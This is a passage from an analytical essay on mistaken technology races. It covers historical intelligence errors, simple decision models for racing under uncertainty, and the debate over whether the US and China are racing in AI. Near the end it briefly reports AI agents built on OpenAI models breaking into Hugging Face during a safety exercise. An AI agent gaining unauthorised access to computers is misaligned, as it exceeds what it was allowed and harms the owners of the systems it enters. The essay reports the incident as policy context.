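| MX and Trident II, 1970s and 1980s | yes | missiles less accurate than believed (pace error) | two new missiles | partly |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | partly | Japan far from machine intelligence (pace error) | $1 billion over ten years | some of the money |
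| MCC research consortium, 1983 | yes | as above | $300 million over eight years | yes |

In 13 of these 16 cases, a belief in a race is at least partly documented. Of those beliefs, only the one behind the hydrogen bomb was plainly right from the start. Most of the cases were included because writers had already identified them as mistakes, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of all such beliefs turn out to be right.

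The column on causes is more informative, because the way the cases were chosen should exaggerate the role of beliefs. People remember these episodes as races set off by fear. Even so, a false belief was clearly the main cause of the whole speed-up in only two cases, the bomber gap and MCC. In most of the other cases in which the belief was false, the actor had further reasons to build the technology, and the belief made it build sooner or buy more.

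### A sample that would give a base rate

To find a base rate, a researcher would have to collect beliefs before looking up how they turned out. Belfield suggested limiting the question to the United States during and after the Second World War, and for the years after 1950 the declassified NIEs would be a good place to start. The researcher could draw a random sample of them and record each judgement about whether a rival was pursuing a capability and when the rival would have it. Someone who does not know the outcomes should record the judgements and decide in advance how large an error to allow. For example, a date might count as right if it is off by one year but not if it is off by five.

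Forecasts that repeat the same assumption from year to year should count as one belief. This would make the sample much smaller, since Wohlstetter's 51 predictions might count as only four or five beliefs. For a random sample of 13 independent beliefs, the usual margin of error is up to 27 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 100 beliefs.

NIEs record what analysts thought, which may differ from what presidents, legislators and scientists believed. The researcher would also need the papers in which leaders decided whether to speed up a programme, including cases where they received a warning and did nothing. To find missed races, the researcher would need to list the programmes that rivals are now known to have run and check what other governments believed about each one at the time. Both searches should cover several countries, because American estimators' habits in the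 Cold War may not be typical.

Some cases would be impossible to settle because the rival's archives are still closed. The researcher should keep them in the sample and mark them as unresolved. Governments are most likely to withhold the records of programmes they wanted to hide, so leaving these cases out would make fears of secret programmes look less accurate than they were.

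## Whether to race when the rival's effort is uncertain

A government that suspects a rival of racing usually has to decide before it can be sure, and racing needlessly may do far more or far less harm than holding back while the rival races. Christian Ruhl, Belfield's co-author on the Bulletin article, made this point in a comment on *Are you really in a race?*, where he said he thought Belfield's account suffered from hindsight bias. When the atomic scientists pressed for a bomb, one possible outcome was that a murderous totalitarian regime would get it first and permanently dominate its region or become a global superpower. Ruhl argued that people in their position should weigh the possible outcomes, and that scepticism about the rival is not obviously the right response.

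Belfield largely agreed. He had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". In his reply, he said that what Americans did in 1939–42 and around 1957–59 was defensible. But he thought accurate information would have been valuable in both periods, and he found it striking that the build-ups continued after the truth was known.

A belief can also turn out to be right even if the evidence for it was no better than the evidence for the alternatives. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, gives the example of Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had clearly better reasons or more evidence than the officials who disagreed. A decision to race should therefore be judged by the probabilities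 and consequences that people could see when they made it.

### A simple model

Let p be the chance that the rival is racing, and L the loss if it wins unopposed. Let r be the share of that loss that one's own racing would avert, and H the harm that racing does, including its cost, its accidents and the dangers of having the technology sooner. Racing averts an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worthwhile if

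p × r × L > H

Suppose L is 100, r is 0.5 and H is 5, in arbitrary units. Racing then makes sense if p is above 0.1. The table shows the losses when p is 0.3.

| | Rival is racing (30%) | Rival is not racing (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not race | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Race | 55 | 5 | 20 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | 55 | 0 | 16.5 |

Racing is the right choice here even though the rival is probably idle, which is Ruhl's point. But learning the truth first would reduce the expected harm by another 3.5 units, which is (1 − p) × H, the expected harm of racing against an idle rival. A government can therefore be right to race and still have good reason to spend heavily on finding out whether it needs to.

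The threshold for p is H / (r × L). If the high confidence that Belfield asks for means 90 percent, H would have to be 45, nearly as large as the loss that racing averts. He fears that people working on AI will call for a sprint once a rival has more than a 10 percent chance of developing it first, which is roughly the threshold these numbers give.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about H and L. Belfield counts a great deal toward H. For example, he suggests that governments might have had a much better chance of agreeing on international control of nuclear weapons if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. Ruhl's totalitarian superpower makes L larger instead. If L were 10,000 and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to 0.001, and hardly any intelligence report could justify standing down. But a weapon powerful enough to let one regime dominate the world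 is probably also dangerous when another country hurries to build it, so H should usually rise too.

The value of intelligence also depends heavily on how reliable it is. Suppose an agency gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the rival is racing. If it reports no race, the chance of one falls from 30 percent to about 9.7 percent, barely below the threshold. The government can then stand down, but it gains so little that the agency's work is worth only 0.1 units, compared with 3.5 for certain knowledge. An agency that is right 95 percent of the time is worth about 2.7. Better intelligence, the general remedy in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, may therefore achieve little until it is very reliable. This also helps explain why Groves would not act on a British judgement he thought was probably correct.

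Starting late may avert less of the loss than starting early. In the example, waiting for a definite answer is worthwhile only if r stays above about 0.38.

### When a sprint makes the rival start

In the model so far, an idle rival stays idle. Jervis quotes an argument for arming that depends on the same assumption. Richard Perle, explaining the views of the senator he then worked for, said that when in doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, the United States would need them, and if not, it would only have wasted money. In 1950, American troops approached the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, and China intervened. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, had been similarly confident, saying there was no danger of the Chinese intervening to defend themselves because they understood that the United States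 did not threaten them.

Let q be the chance that a sprint provokes an idle rival into racing. This possibility adds an expected loss of (1 − p) × q × (1 − r) × L to racing, because racing averts only part of the loss from the race it provokes. The threshold for p rises from 0.1 to 0.25 if q is 0.2, and to 0.55 if the rival is certain to respond. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, racing is still better than holding back, but by 3 units instead of 10, and learning first whether the rival is racing is now worth 10.5 units. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because they assume that a rival that starts late is as likely to win as one already under way.

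How a rival will respond depends partly on what it wants, and Jervis describes two models of conflict that make opposite assumptions about this. In the spiral model, often associated with the First World War, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility, and the threats each relies on confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, which draws on the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their concessions encourage the mistake. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes conciliation as safer in a spiral, because punishment makes a frightened state more belligerent, and firmness as safer against an aggressor, especially one that knows it is an aggressor and will take any concession as weakness.

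Jervis thinks supporters of the two models disagree mainly about a particular state's intentions. He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are dramatic and cooperative ones attract little notice. But growing hostility does not prove that a misunderstanding caused it. American and Japanese threats escalated through the 1930s because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight to prevent Japanese domination.

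In a suspected technology race, the same sprint could deter an ambitious rival or frighten a cautious one into competing, so it matters which kind the rival is. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) makes a similar distinction between greedy and insecure states. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but a government facing an insecure one also has to consider the security dilemma.

### Suboptimal arming

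Racing can be unwise even if the rival is racing too. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's circumstances require a build-up, arming is the best policy even though it might provoke a war. If they do not, the build-up is "suboptimal" and leaves the state less secure. Glaser thinks these unnecessary races are the ones that make war needlessly likely.

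A mistaken race therefore does not always involve suboptimal arming. In the example with p at 0.3, a government that sprints against an idle rival has made a factual mistake, but it may have chosen the best policy given its evidence. A government may also know exactly what its rival is building and still respond with a weapon that makes both countries less safe.

Scholars disagree about which build-ups count as mistaken races. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a scholarly discussion of a book by Brendan Rittenhouse Green, describes the mainstream view that further nuclear competition became pointless once both superpowers had large nuclear forces. Green challenges this view by asking why the superpowers, especially the United States, kept competing between 1969 and 1979. Their leaders may have made a mistake for ten years, or they may have seen advantages that the mainstream theory leaves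 out, in which case the arming may not have been suboptimal.

### When more information makes a race more dangerous

In the simple model, learning the truth never hurts a government, because it can ignore what it learns. This may not hold when both sides learn about each other and adjust.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model could apply to other dangerous technologies. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its technology has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

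A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. For two teams the results are:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of μ / 2e.
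- If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x / (1 + e), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead divided by e. That is just safe enough that the other team would not gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety. The table applies these rules to two examples.

| Chance of disaster with two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
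|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both examples, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions, because a team in that state has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is weak. Public knowledge of capabilities is sometimes more dangerous than private knowledge and sometimes less. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if its competitor is weaker still. When both teams' capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close.

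The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one, since a slightly weaker team might get lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this in a similar model of two states. The chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where its lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows very large, the better score always wins, as it does for Armstrong and colleagues.

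Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut back on safety in order to win. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is decisive enough for small leads to matter a great deal. In one of their examples, with strong enmity, this happens once decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning.

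Extra effort may have more influence on who wins a race as scientists grow surer how to build the technology. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the Americans were certain enough to forecast when they would have a bomb. If this pattern is common, governments could share information about their progress more safely early in a race than near its end.

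These results give little reason to hide the truth about a rival that has no programme or is far behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a leader chooses full safety if its lead is at least e. The danger comes from discovering that a rival is close, and a government cannot know in advance what its spies will find.

Neither model directly represents a mistaken race. Both assume that everyone is competing and that states start with accurate ideas of how capable a typical rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate a state taking risks because it believes it is far behind, but the United States was ahead, and Khrushchev's boasts had made American beliefs less accurate. The models also give both sides the same kind of information, whereas an intelligence service tries to learn about a rival without revealing anything in return.

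### Hedging and deciding when to stop

Racing and waiting are seldom the only choices. Fredrik Lundberg, a reader of the Bulletin article, pointed out that the Allies also tried to prevent a German bomb by winning the war before Germany could finish one and by sabotaging heavy water production in Norway. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races, examines an agreement in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sabotage is hard to justify in peacetime, and sharing discoveries with Nazi Germany was hardly an option, but either approach could lower L without an all-out race.

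Jervis advises states that cannot be sure of a rival's intentions to choose policies that will not end in disaster if their assumptions are wrong. He admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how. A state facing a possible race can begin with work that saves time later but commits little money. Suppose that a first stage causes 1 of the 5 units of harm, keeps r at 0.5 and lasts until the truth is known. With p at 0.3 and no danger of provoking the rival, the expected loss is 17.2, compared with 20 for an immediate sprint. Even if the slower start reduces r to 0.45, the loss is 18.7. In early 1942 the American atomic programme was at such a stage, as it had not yet moved from research to production.

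A cautious first stage may still alarm the rival. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. Research is less threatening than a deployed weapon, but it is easier to hide, and a rival that discovers some of it may suspect there is more.

Review dates can keep the first stage from turning into a sprint by default. Belfield thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. He argues that in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the organisations that benefited from the work influenced how leaders thought about the money already spent and the need for the weapons. A review is most useful just before a large commitment, such as building a factory, and the reviewers should not depend on the programme for their budgets or careers.

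Officials should also write down, before they begin, what evidence would make them stop. Jervis notes that people exaggerate the value of a goal to justify their effort, and sometimes form beliefs to fit what they have already done. In early 1943 Groves could have promised to reconsider the pace of the Manhattan Project if, by the end of the year, the Allies had found no German plant large enough to make material for a bomb and could still follow Heisenberg's movements. British intelligence reported almost exactly this at the end of 1943. Groves might still have wanted to continue at full speed because of the war with Japan, but he would have had to make that case to Roosevelt openly. He would also have had to keep the conditions secret from Germany, which could otherwise have hidden its plants and left Heisenberg where the Allies could see him.

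## Whether the United States and China are racing in AI

American officials and company leaders have said for years that the United States is racing China to develop artificial intelligence. Some mean a contest for customers or for military advantage. Others mean a contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. Some of these contests could be real even if others are not.

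### What Washington believes

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of falling behind date from then. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

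By 2024 the idea that the United States was racing China had official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Critics objected that the commission gave little evidence of a Chinese programme to race against. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". It opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, disputes this claim. At a Senate hearing where Altman testified, senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

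Politicians may say such things for effect, so what they say in private is better evidence of what they believe. In January 2025 two Axios journalists reported that President Biden's senior advisers had been unusually blunt in background conversations. The journalists wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The advisers may also have been speaking for effect, since they were talking to reporters, but the administration had also acted on the belief, at some cost, by restricting what American chip companies could sell.

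Officials under President Trump have often meant something different by a race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant the world ran on American technology. Belief in a race is therefore well documented, but the race Sacks described was for market share, whereas Biden's advisers feared that China might reach a finish line first.

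### Competing, and perhaps close behind

Nobody seriously disputes that China competes in AI. Its government promotes the use of AI across the economy, and its companies publish some of the best open models, which anyone can download and run. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who has criticised talk of an AI race, accepts that the two countries will remain rivals. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the world standard for open models.

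The size of the American lead is harder to judge. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, four months later. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts a group of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. In the autumn of 2026 Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States was still ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

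Two models whose test scores differ by only a few percentage points can still differ greatly in ability. If the best model answers 90 percent of a test's questions correctly and another answers 87 percent, the second makes 30 percent more mistakes, and a test on which both score near the top is a poor measure of how they would do on harder work. The second model may also be further behind in time, or less far behind, than the scores suggest.

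Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones partly by copying them. A company can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The American company Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A company that relies on copying can stay close behind but will struggle to overtake, because another company has to make each advance first. This should reassure Americans who fear that China will win, but not those who want a long lead. Chinese engineers also have ideas worth copying. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

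Chinese companies have far less money and fewer advanced chips than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the leading developers, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Arbel and Tokson think this gap matters less than it did before o1, which showed that a better method could achieve what had seemed to require more computing power. An American forecaster might therefore underestimate China by looking only at chips and spending, or overestimate it by looking only at test scores.

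### Whether Beijing is sprinting

The most alarming claim is that the Chinese government is making an all-out effort to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Most published evidence is against it. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither. It mainly aims to raise economic output and cope with an ageing population by using AI in many industries. China's chief planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, the government has also made no concerted move to bring China's computing power under central control, which a state effort to build AGI on the American model would need.

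Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project either. They reported that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, although they may have changed their minds as AI has advanced since 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued elsewhere that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, write more cautiously that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first.

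Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. In March 2026 the government promised in its new Five-Year Plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is a mild commitment, and the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which may suggest a versatile tool rather than a machine more intelligent than people. Still, the subject now appears in the country's main planning document.

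A government can also lie about its plans, as the Soviet Union did about biological weapons. If AI+ were a lie, it would waste a lot of money and work, because Chinese officials and companies are supposed to carry it out. But Beijing could carry out AI+ and also pursue AGI in secret, and the published plan would look the same either way.

Whether American observers conclude that China is racing or not, they risk assuming that it thinks about AI as they do. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley think the way to AGI is to train ever larger language models on ever more chips, and they may assume that Beijing agrees. But several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that AGI requires the ability to act in the physical world. If the government took their advice, a Chinese sprint might look like a huge investment in robotics. The absence of a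 giant national data centre is therefore good evidence that China is not sprinting in the American style, but weaker evidence that it is not sprinting in another way.

### What outsiders can see

Today anyone can download and test many of China's best AI models, whereas the CIA could not buy and test a Soviet missile in 1960. This makes a mistake on the scale of the missile gap less likely, at least about the models that companies release. Outsiders know much less about what companies and governments keep to themselves.

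| Evidence | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | the least that a developer can do | the developer may have a better model, or may have copied this one |
| Data centres and power supplies | roughly how much computing is possible | the same machines can serve customers or train a new model |
| Published research and plans | what scientists and officials are working on openly | secret work does not appear |
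| Training runs | how ambitious the next model is | outsiders seldom learn of them until the model comes out |

The data centres for a very large programme would be hard to hide, like the missile bases that Roland Inlow looked for in 1960. But a photograph of a data centre, unlike one of a missile base, does not show what the site is for. Rendall and colleagues add that AI cannot be counted the way aircraft and missiles can, and that the tests used to measure it are often unreliable, so two governments with the same information may disagree about who is ahead.

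Secrecy may be a useful warning sign. Belfield suggested watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, but so far Chinese companies have been giving away their models. If several companies stopped doing so at about the same time, that would be concerning, though they might only have decided to charge for their work.

### What Washington has hurried

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that required AI companies to report basic safety information. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which he said had restricted American companies without any sign that China would restrict its own. R1 came out too late to have prompted the decision, though a general fear of China may have contributed to it.

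In the Action Plan six months later, the White House proposed to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage states from passing their own AI laws and have the government, especially the military, buy more AI. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has since ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems. He said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system might not do what people want. This is the clearest official statement that the United States should accept more danger in order to move faster.

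Companies and investors have also cited the race with China when opposing regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. The following year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument, but the Senate rejected the ban.

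Military spending gives less support to the idea of a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race. The Pentagon's own requests for AI, which it counts more narrowly, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This growth of about 31 percent a year is well above Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but that threshold applies to whole military budgets, and AI remained a very small part of the Pentagon's budget.

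Most of the money spent on AI is private. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the backers of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that Trump endorsed, justify the investment by the need to stay competitive in the AI race. Scharre would not count such spending towards an arms race, because most private AI investment has nothing to do with weapons. The spending could still be part of a mistaken race if a false belief about China had caused it.

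### Would American companies have raced anyway?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and they have often overtaken one another. For example, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to get ahead of Google. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the only race to AGI is the one between mainly American companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints. Both writers accept that the companies are racing, and that race is enough to explain most of the spending on data centres.

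Commercial rivalry explains government policy less well, but fear of China doesn't fully explain it either, because believers in the race have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Biden's administration restricted chip exports and required safety reports. Trump's administration dropped the reporting requirement and, in December 2025, agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, as Babic and Wong (2026) report in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Anthropic has used the race to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

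The export controls are the best example of a policy that the belief caused. They cost American companies sales, and the officials behind them feared that China would reach AGI first. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes how the Biden administration steadily tightened the controls for two years from autumn 2022. But they were meant to slow China down, not to speed up American work. A government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the world probably wouldn't sell its rival the chips to build it, so the decision to sell China the H200 suggests that the belief has weakened, or that officials now care more about market share.

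Many of the people who warn of a race would profit from one. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018 while they were questioning him about Facebook's handling of personal data. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the leading American AI companies present themselves as too strategically important to fail. Among the critics, Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research institutes that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, though that would give it a reason to criticize the race story less.

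Companies also cut corners without a foreign rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect contributed to a crash in 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. AI companies might likewise skip tests under pressure from investors, and a better understanding of China would not stop them.

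### The case that the race is real

There is a good argument for racing even if China is not yet making an all-out effort. AI systems may soon do much of the work of improving AI, which might let a country with a small lead quickly gain a large one, perhaps large enough to threaten its rivals' nuclear forces. Chinese leaders may not believe this now, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that they would "wake up" to AGI. With capable companies and engineers already in place, they could start an all-out effort much faster than Germany could have in 1942. Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to make its AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both think a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI first.

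Much depends on whether a lead would grow. Arbel and Tokson think self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. Even exponential progress might not widen a lead. If a system's capability, measured on some scale, doubled every four months in both countries and China were eight months behind, China would always have a quarter of America's capability. With the same eight-month lag, the ratio would widen only if the leader's doubling time shortened. But a constant ratio might be decisive if a system four times as capable could do something its rival could not stop.

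The leader would also have to use its advantage before others caught up. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that the United States would then use its lead to work on safety. Hegseth's remark is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

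Some people think AGI is a fantasy. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of it appearing by 2041 at about zero. If he is right, the main error is overestimating what the winner would gain, as it was with Japan's Fifth Generation computers. But in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect AGI sooner. Lindsay's confidence is therefore a weak basis for policy, although he is right that both hopes and fears of AGI help to sell AI products.

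Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks that people on both sides of this argument give too much weight to what rivals are doing. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city learns nothing about what is inside from seeing its neighbours pull hard. On this view, even proof that China was racing to build advanced AI would not show that the United States should race too. But that proof would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the technology will probably benefit the country that builds it, or who expects to suffer from a rival's AI whether or not their own country builds it.

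Talk of a race may also help start one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the first line of the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's remark, but it suggests how American fears of a sprint could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who would oppose one.

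### Calls to slow down and talks with China

Amodei had long argued that democracies must stay ahead. In September 2026 his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that AI companies coordinate the speed of their progress and that governments cooperate. Altman said he agreed. Trump disagreed, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind, so Trump's claim, if true, supports Amodei's case at least as well as his own.

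Later that month Trump met Xi Jinping, and their governments agreed to begin regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name for the talks. The name misleadingly suggests that the talks are about machines more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. The Chinese version of the agreement, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks an AI dialogue.

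The incident channel is a response to events such as the one in July, when hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo told VOA that the channel would likely be used if an agent gained unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

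In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI to prevent misunderstandings and accidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The talks could give each side a better idea of the other's progress, but the announced terms do not require either government to disclose its training runs.
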